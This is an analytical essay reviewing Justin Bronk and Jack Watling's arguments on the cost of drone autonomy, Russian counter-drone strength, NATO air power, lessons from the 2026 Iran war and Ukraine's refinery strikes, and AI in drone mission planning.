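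Drones that coordinate can also avoid attacking the same target twice. If ten drones each choose one of ten vehicles at random, and all of them hit, they will strike an average of about 6.5 different vehicles. If they share out the targets, they will strike all ten, which is 54% more. On these assumptions, coordination is worth up to 54% of the price of the drone. But pilots who can talk to one another already get much of this benefit. Recognising whether a vehicle is out of action, rather than just hit, takes better sensors and more processing.

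Robert Tollast is more optimistic than Bronk. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), he argues that chips, high-definition cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, are now cheap enough for armies to use up like ammunition. He says one operator can now manage 100 drones, whereas a 2007 study predicted that nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles. Better software also helps to stop the drones' signals interfering with one another, the problem that kept Ukrainian FPV teams 500 metres apart.

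Tollast doesn't give a price for a complete drone, and he uses "swarm" more loosely than Bronk and Watling. Much of what he describes is one person directing many drones through planning software, which doesn't require the drones to make decisions as a group. This reduces the number of crews needed, a saving that isn't counted in the cost of munitions. He accepts that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

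Bronk's main example from the war is Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian strategic bombers with 117 partly autonomous drones. Open-source software made it possible, so the autonomy did not have to be expensive. But the bombers were parked at airfields, so the drones did not have to search for moving targets. Bronk and Watling had already accepted that drones can do hugely disproportionate damage to targets without proper defences.

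### Cheap guidance modules

Terminal-guidance modules are harder to reconcile with Bronk's argument, because even a cheap FPV can carry this form of autonomy. The Fourth Law, a company run by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, makes the TFL-1 module that guides the Lupynis drone. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, The Fourth Law and Vyriy Drone, a large FPV manufacturer, announced in September 2025 that they had begun mass-producing FPVs with terminal guidance. Azhnyuk expected most frontline drones to have similar systems within six to nine months, which meant by June 2026 at the latest. Dozens of units fly the Lupynis, but that is not enough to show that he was right about most drones.

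The module reportedly costs about $50, but that figure is unconfirmed, and a company that sells modules has an interest in advertising a low price and a high hit rate. Still, the case for buying one does not depend on the exact price. On the $1,000 drone above, a $50 module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 20% to 21%. A $500 module would have to raise it to 30%.

Such a module can be cheap because it does so little. It uses the drone's existing camera, and the pilot has already chosen the target. Bronk described this kind of homing to Flaig in the same interview in which he warned about the cost of more advanced modes, so the low price of these modules does not contradict his warning.

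One of his more specific judgements has held up less well. In 2024, Bronk and Watling thought that AI object recognition would probably be too expensive for a platoon's scout drone. By November 2026, Sylvia's RUSI commentary described machine vision as common on Ukrainian strike and reconnaissance drones. Sylvia doesn't give their prices, and some may cost well above $2,500, but the technology seems to have become affordable on cheaper drones than Bronk and Watling expected.

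Software costs almost nothing to copy, so buying in bulk can make autonomy cheaper, although every drone still needs its own thermal camera. For example, if a company spends $5 million a year on training and updating a program that recognises vehicles, this adds $5,000 to the cost of each drone at sales of 1,000 a year, but $50 at sales of 100,000.

But the company has to keep paying because the enemy's equipment keeps changing. Sylvia expects people to operate Ukraine's anti-drone turrets by remote control for some time yet, partly because software is expensive to train.

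### How fast the computing limit is easing

Bronk and Watling wrote in 2024 that AI was radically cutting the cost of some abilities but brought hardware and power demands of its own. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research institute, forecasts how long those demands will keep the most capable AI off small drones. It examines general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task. Such a model might let a drone make sense of an unfamiliar situation and change its plan without contacting anyone, which a program trained only to recognise vehicles could not do.

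GovAI largely supports Bronk's view for now. More capable models need chips that weigh more, cost more and use more power. GovAI therefore expects armies to put sophisticated autonomy first on small numbers of large, expensive drones, or to run it on computers elsewhere. Drones that rely on remote computers again need a link that jamming can cut. Small, mass-produced drones will have more limited abilities.

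However, this may not last long. Today's best models need too much memory to fit on a drone, but GovAI thinks that equally capable ones could fit on most drones in as little as one to three years, if models keep getting more efficient at the current rate. Chips have improved more slowly. In his RUSI commentary on swarms, Tollast says that Nvidia's latest small computers can process almost ten times as much data as the one it released in 2015, which works out at about 23% a year. The forecast therefore depends mainly on models getting smaller, and it doesn't cover how much the chips will cost.

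A model that fits may still not be good enough to use. GovAI found that general-purpose models are too slow for many drone tasks and have not yet performed reliably in varied conditions. Money alone doesn't solve this, because even the US military, which can afford expensive drones, has drones that still rely heavily on pilots, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds.

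Smaller models will also do less to reduce the cost of sensors. Better software may get more out of a blurred thermal image, but it can't recognise a tank that the camera doesn't pick up. A drone that has to find its own targets in thick fog will still need something like radar, and the power and cooling to run it.

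## What Bronk concludes for Western forces and military AI

In his 2025 essay for RUSI, Bronk argued that NATO should not shift spending on a large scale from shells, missiles and aircraft to more capable drones. He disputes that masses of FPVs and one-way attack drones could replace the alliance's traditional firepower. He does not object to buying drones, and he thinks no NATO army should go to war with Russia without strong defences against them.

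One reason Bronk gives is that Russia has the best counter-drone defences in the world, and Ukraine's dependence on drones keeps improving them. Another is that Ukraine was losing ground in 2025 despite its skill with drones. He also argues that NATO would get a better return from air power, where it is already strong.

### An enemy with years of practice

Bronk describes a Russian army with counter-drone defences at every level. Jammers and short-range air defences protect its units, nets and cage armour cover its vehicles and positions, and even hastily trained infantry learn to shoot at drones. Because Ukraine is short of men and shells, Russia can concentrate on defending against drones. In the summer of 2024, Russia set up Rubicon, a centre for drone warfare. A year later, casualties among Ukrainian drone crews were rising rapidly as Russian forces located their hiding places and struck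 them with artillery, glide bombs and drones.

Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, described the same contest in the spring of 2026. In Hvylya's *15 soldiers per kilometer*, he says that most of the fighting is now between drone units trying to drive each other away, and that the front shifts when one side succeeds. This supports Bronk's warning about drone crews. But it also strengthens the case for having drones, since an army with few crews could lose this contest before its infantry met the enemy.

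Bronk gives no measurements to support ranking Russia first. In The Times' *Lessons US and Gulf could learn from Ukraine’s air defence warriors* (2026), he calls Ukraine "unquestionably one of the leaders in the world" in commanding and controlling air defences. Some of Russia's experience will go out of date. A jammer set up to defeat a Ukrainian radio may do little at first against a different NATO radio, though Russia's organisation and training would carry over better.

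The argument from Russian strength also applies to aircraft. Bronk says that the more attention Russia gives to Ukrainian drones, the less it has for NATO's traditional strengths. But in RUSI's *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare is Critical for NATO’s Airpower Edge*, he warns that Russian radars and electronic warfare are adapting faster and faster, and that European air forces must keep up to preserve their existing capabilities. This suggests that Russia has not neglected the threat from jets.

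### What losing ground shows

Bronk doubts that Western armies would greatly improve their prospects by buying tens or hundreds of thousands of drones like Ukraine's, more slowly and with less experience. According to President Zelensky, Ukraine built more than 2 million FPVs and 100,000 long-range drones in 2024. Its target for 2025 was 4.5 million drones, or about 100,000 every eight days. Even so, Russia had more troops in the war than at any time since 2022, and they were still advancing slowly.

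That is a good argument against a small Western purchase, but a weaker one against drones themselves. Bronk largely credits them with preventing big Russian breakthroughs in 2024 and early 2025, so Ukraine would almost certainly have lost more ground without them. To show that drones fall short, he would need to compare Ukraine with an equally outnumbered army that had spent the money on artillery instead of drones. His closest comparison is with Ukraine's first two years of full-scale war, when massed artillery, anti-tank missiles and motivated infantry inflicted devastating defeats on Russia. But Ukraine faced a smaller Russian force then, and its 2023 counter-offensive failed even though it had Western tanks and artillery.

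NATO also has different aims from an army trying to recover territory. A commenter on *NATO is dangerously unaware of its military vulnerability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody has found a way to use drones in fast, successful offensives, and that this suits NATO because it mainly wants to defend itself, so a stalemate would be good enough. Bronk and Watling (2025) set a higher standard in *Rebalancing European Joint Fires to Deter Russia*, which says NATO must be able to defeat a Russian incursion "within politically acceptable timeframes". By that standard, NATO would have failed if Russia seized part of a Baltic state and drones then froze the front for three years.

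By the spring of 2026, it was less clear that Ukraine was still losing ground. Kofman said analysts' estimates of how much territory each side took in March varied considerably because a grey zone had replaced the continuous front line. Bronk was also more hopeful when he spoke to an Australian seminar in April, according to Laird's account of the talk, *Air and Missile Defense, Precision Strike, and the Indo-Pacific* (2026). Bronk said Ukraine's mobilisation reforms were working and its army had grown slightly every month since January, while Russia was keeping its numbers steady only by coercing conscripts into signing contracts. If more soldiers helped Ukraine hold on, a shortage of soldiers probably explains some of the ground it lost in 2025, and drones explain less of the loss.

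### What a cheap bomb needs

Bronk's alternative depends on air superiority, which means enough control of the sky for one's own aircraft to operate without prohibitive interference. Once jets can get through, a guided bomb costing $20,000 to $30,000 can destroy an armoured vehicle, a supply dump or a command post, and each jet carries several. A Defense News report on the essay compares that price with about $1 million for an ATACMS, a US ground-launched ballistic missile. Kofman told Defense News that NATO should use drones to add to its existing advantages, such as precision strike and better-trained personnel.

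However, these bombs have no engine, so a jet has to release them within a few tens of kilometres of the target, well inside the range of Russia's larger air defence missiles. Bronk accepts this and makes his price comparison only for a war in which NATO already has air superiority, or at least access. The comparison should also include the cost of gaining that superiority or access. Suppose it takes $2 billion in missiles and lost aircraft to suppress the defences. Spread over 20,000 bombs, that adds $100,000 to the cost of each. If the air force drops only 2,000 before the war ends or the defences recover, it adds $1 million, and each bomb costs as much as the ATACMS.

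Drones are important to Bronk's plan for suppressing Russian air defences. Ground forces would send cheap attack drones and decoys to occupy the radars and use up the missiles, so that artillery and aircraft could get better weapons through to the launchers. Ukraine has used similar tactics since 2023 to hit Russian S-400 batteries with ATACMS. Those strikes destroyed individual batteries but did not let Ukrainian jets fly freely over Russian lines, so they are only partial evidence that the plan would work.

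In Politico's *5 ways the Iran war shows NATO is not ready to fight* (2026), Bronk says that with air superiority over a contested area, "even Europe on its own could devastate Russian forces in the field". He suggests buying more AGM-88Gs, American missiles that home in on radars from up to 300 km away. But his 2025 paper *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* lists airborne jamming of enemy radars and communications among the areas where NATO depends most on the United States. Europe has no real equivalent of the Growler, the US Navy's jamming aircraft.

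American help may also be scarce. A guest commentary for RUSI cites a CSIS estimate that the United States used more than 1,000 air-launched stand-off weapons and about half its Patriot missiles in the 2026 war with Iran, and says that rebuilding the stocks will take four to five years. CFR's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* argues that there is no practical, cost-effective way to mass-produce enough high-tech munitions for a long war against a great power. Guided bombs are less of a problem, since Bronk says existing factories can easily make them in quantity. But NATO is short of the weapons it would need before it could use those bombs.

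### What the war with Iran adds

Bronk's example of air power used well was Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran, in which small drones launched by special forces helped open the way for jets. He says in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2025) that Israel had weakened Iran's air defences so much that it could send fighters, and even medium-altitude drones, into Iranian airspace every day.

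The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Laird reports that Bronk considered the American air campaign an operational success, with thousands of targets hit, but warned against treating it as a landmark victory over air defences. Israel had already dismantled most of Iran's network in 2024 and 2025, so the Americans faced only its remnants. The campaign therefore provides little evidence of how NATO would fare against Russia's defences.

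The political results were poor. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) describes six weeks of the most intensive bombing since the start of the Iraq war, followed by a deal that was "a draw at best". According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, Iran still carried out more than 5,000 missile and drone attacks on its Gulf neighbours. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* finds that in the first week Iran used its drones mainly to disrupt infrastructure and make the defenders use up expensive interceptors. *The Strait of Hormuz offers a lesson in air denial* (Bremer and Grieco, 2026) concludes that the United States "does not have air superiority where it counts".

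Bronk attributes much of the failure to Washington's announced aim of regime change, which gave Iran's leaders strong reason to fight on. His case for NATO also involves a different task for air power, which would have to destroy an army crossing a border rather than make a government give in, as it had to in Iran.

But Iran's continued attacks are a warning for NATO, because they show that a country can go on launching drones after losing control of its own skies. Russia would aim many of its drones at the airfields NATO's jets need. Bronk told Politico that at the rate Russia builds one-way attack drones, NATO allies would run out of their best air defence missiles within weeks. He told the Australian seminar that the Gulf states alone fired more than 2,000 Patriot PAC-3 interceptors during the war at about $6 million each, which comes to roughly $12 billion.

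Bronk wants cheaper interceptors, such as the laser-guided AGR-20 rocket, and concrete shelters for aircraft. He notes that some Ukrainian airbases have been attacked more than a hundred times and still launch sorties, because crews disperse and conceal their aircraft and tow them into the treeline when a warning comes. If NATO air forces don't learn to do the same, Russia's cheap drones could keep NATO aircraft, and the cheap bombs they carry, on the ground.

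### Burning refineries

The best evidence that drones can do more than Bronk thinks comes from Russia's fuel supply. In *Precise Mass in Action*, Plichta studied Ukraine's long-range drone attacks on Russian military and industrial sites between June 2022 and January 2025. He found that the attacks did Russia severe harm even though its air defences could shoot the drones down.

The damage has grown since then. In RUSI's *Ukraine Has Imposed a Kerosene Shortage on Russia*, Stanimir Dobrev writes that fuel shortages began in Crimea and the Far East in 2025 and spread across almost the whole country. Between 18 May and 12 July 2026, local media in all but two of Russia's 83 regions reported petrol stations running out of some type of fuel. More than a third of Russia's international airports face supply problems, and the government has banned petrol exports until the end of January 2027.

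Dobrev also estimates that Russia has lost 30–50% of its refining capacity. This figure is less certain because he infers it from a ban on diesel exports. Russia normally uses only about half of its diesel at home, so if it has none left to export, it may have lost up to half its output. But a government might also ban exports as a precaution, well before losses reached that level.

Bronk does not dispute that refineries are good targets. In his April talk, he said Ukraine may need 250 to 400 drones, at $30,000 to $50,000 each, to hit a meaningful target reliably. That is $7.5 million to $20 million per target, and he thinks the small warheads that get through do little damage to factories or hardened military sites, which do not burn as refineries do. Even at his highest figure, Ukraine could attack ten refineries for $200 million, about the price of 33 PAC-3 interceptors. That is a bargain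 if it helps to cause a national fuel shortage. His scepticism about large numbers of cheap drones may be right for most targets, but refineries are an important exception.

But the campaign has taken time. In July 2025 Russia first banned petrol exports because of the strikes, and the shortages took most of another year to reach nearly every region. NATO could not wait that long to stop an invasion. The threat of such strikes might still help to prevent one, since a Russian government that expected to lose its refineries would have another reason not to attack. Bronk told the seminar that the ability to strike is generally much more coercive before anyone uses it than after.

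### Planning software and the data it needs

Bronk is more optimistic about AI for mission planning than about AI on the drone itself. In their 2024 paper, Bronk and Watling wrote that AI and simpler automated tools had already made planning far quicker, and they expected planning teams to become smaller and need less specialised training. A planner has to choose a route, a height and a way of navigating, and decide what the drone should do if it loses its link. Software can compare many more combinations of these choices than a person can.

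But the software needs data on which frequencies the enemy is jamming, where its air defences are, what the ground looks like and where friendly drones are flying. AI cannot create this information. If an air defence launcher moved last night and nobody noticed, even the best program may send the drones straight over it.

Bronk and Watling think that only satellites can monitor radio signals in enough detail over a wide area, and that only states can afford such a system. Planners would also need high security clearances to use the results. So even an army with very cheap drones needs an expensive intelligence service to support them. Russia partly substitutes for this by sending some Shahed variants ahead to report on signals along the route, which helps planners choose a safer path for the next salvo.

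Noah Sylvia reached a related conclusion in the November 2026 RUSI commentary on digitalised warfare, which draws on observations and conversations in Ukraine. Sylvia found that AI had mattered less to Ukraine's successes than connecting its systems and data. AI can use data efficiently only after the systems that produce it are connected, and Ukraine's decentralised innovation often makes reliable data hard to get. More Ukrainian teams are trying software that suggests courses of action, but it helps only where they have enough relevant data, staff who know the model's limits, and a model good enough for the job, conditions that Sylvia says are rare.

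Sylvia pays more attention to DELTA, which began as a shared picture of the battlefield and now covers everything from targeting to operational planning. Bronk worries most about collecting data, while Sylvia is more concerned with getting it to the people and programs that need it. NATO has trouble with both. Sdrakas (2026) reports in *Why NATO Needs a Federated EW Cloud Architecture* that the alliance already has plenty of data on enemy signals, but much of it sits in separate national systems that are slow to update and hard to share.

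Andreas Urbanski, who has worked at Google and Airbus, gives AI a much bigger role. In RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, he argues that if machines do most of the fighting in the next war, the winner will be the country that can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million, which today is China. Drones already do much of the fighting in Ukraine, but people still fly most of them and AI handles narrow tasks. Urbanski is describing a future war, so Sylvia's findings cannot rule out his scenario.

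### Updates every six to twelve weeks

Bronk and Watling say that a drone force needs new software, radios, sensors and behaviour every six to twelve weeks, because the enemy keeps learning how to counter the old ones. At the most intense times, Ukrainian teams have made changes every 48 hours. AI is likely to help the enemy adapt faster by analysing unfamiliar signals, and Bronk and Watling expected the time this takes to fall towards two weeks.

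They therefore advise governments to buy separate components instead of complete, sealed systems, and to obtain the legal right to alter the software. They also recommend putting programmers in the drone unit to collect data from each mission and update the software.

Peacetime rules delay changes to drones. Most NATO members treat drones as aircraft, so engineers who modify one must have it certified again before they can fly it for testing. If each version worked for 12 weeks, the next took six months to approve, and engineers started on it only after the enemy had caught up, crews would spend about two-thirds of their time with drones the enemy could jam. Bronk and Watling accept that faster approval would mean less certainty that a drone won't crash or stray, and they leave governments to decide how much risk to take.

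Rules that allow faster updates would not be enough by themselves. In his RUSI commentary on jet drones, Robert Tollast argues that the speed of updates ultimately depends on engineering skills a country has built up over years. Ukraine was already among the fastest at changing its equipment when Russia's jet drones outpaced its interceptors.

In *The future of war is already here*, an article for the radio station LBC, Andriy Dovbenko of UK-Ukraine TechExchange calls for a separate British Drone Force to handle mass production, rapid software updates, electronic warfare and counter-drone defence. He points out that the zone in which drones can find and kill soldiers now stretches up to 30 km in places, and says that Britain lacks a structure to turn its spending, including £142 million for drone and counter-drone technology, into a fighting force.

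Bronk and Watling agree with part of this. They want a specialist battalion to operate most strike drones, and cite Ukrainian General Staff data showing that dedicated units raised the efficiency of some kinds of mission from 10% to as much as 70%. But they see the battalion as support for a larger force that still needs artillery. Ward's article also cites Bronk's view that Britain's world-class experts in signals analysis and mission data, some of whom support the RAF's Typhoon jets, are under pressure and need sustained investment. A new Drone Force would depend on the same experts.

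### Drones as helpers, and the human in the loop

Bronk thinks drones are generally most useful when they help aircraft and artillery hit their targets. The RAF has begun to use them this way. According to the RAF's *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power*, StormShroud is an uncrewed aircraft that blinds enemy radars to protect F-35B and Typhoon pilots. It is the first aircraft in the RAF's Autonomous Collaborative Platforms programme, which Bronk's essay cites as an example of this supporting role.

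Jamming drones may not be cheap. In 2024 Bronk and Watling warned that jamming equipment costs much more than most drone warheads and quickly loses its effect once the enemy has studied it. They also said any new decoy would have to be clearly better value than the American air-launched decoys already on sale. In 2025 Bronk called small jammers that fly close to enemy radars "relatively affordable", which may still be true compared with the jets they protect.

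The RAF is now going beyond support drones. Newdick (2026) reports in *UK Unveils Storm Fighter Loyal Wingman Program* that the RAF launched a programme in July for an uncrewed combat aircraft to fly alongside crewed jets. Bronk and Watling left such aircraft out of their 2024 paper, so its cost estimates don't apply to them.

Bronk and Watling write mainly about the military disadvantages of keeping weapons under human control. They say governments that promise to keep a "human in the loop" impose "very significant constraints" on how drones can work, since many ways to make an attack drone robust involve letting it recognise targets by itself. They caution against exaggerating how new this is, because anti-tank mines, radar-homing missiles and Brimstone are all autonomous weapons in principle. But they do see a difference in safety, as a drone can fly a long way in any direction, making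 it harder for its users to limit where a mistake might happen.

Bronk and Watling are especially wary of putting limits into international law, because a government can change its own policy if war breaks out but cannot easily change a treaty. Supporters of a treaty could use the same fact to argue for one, since a limit that governments can drop when war begins protects nobody during the war. Bronk and Watling do not say how much control a person should keep.
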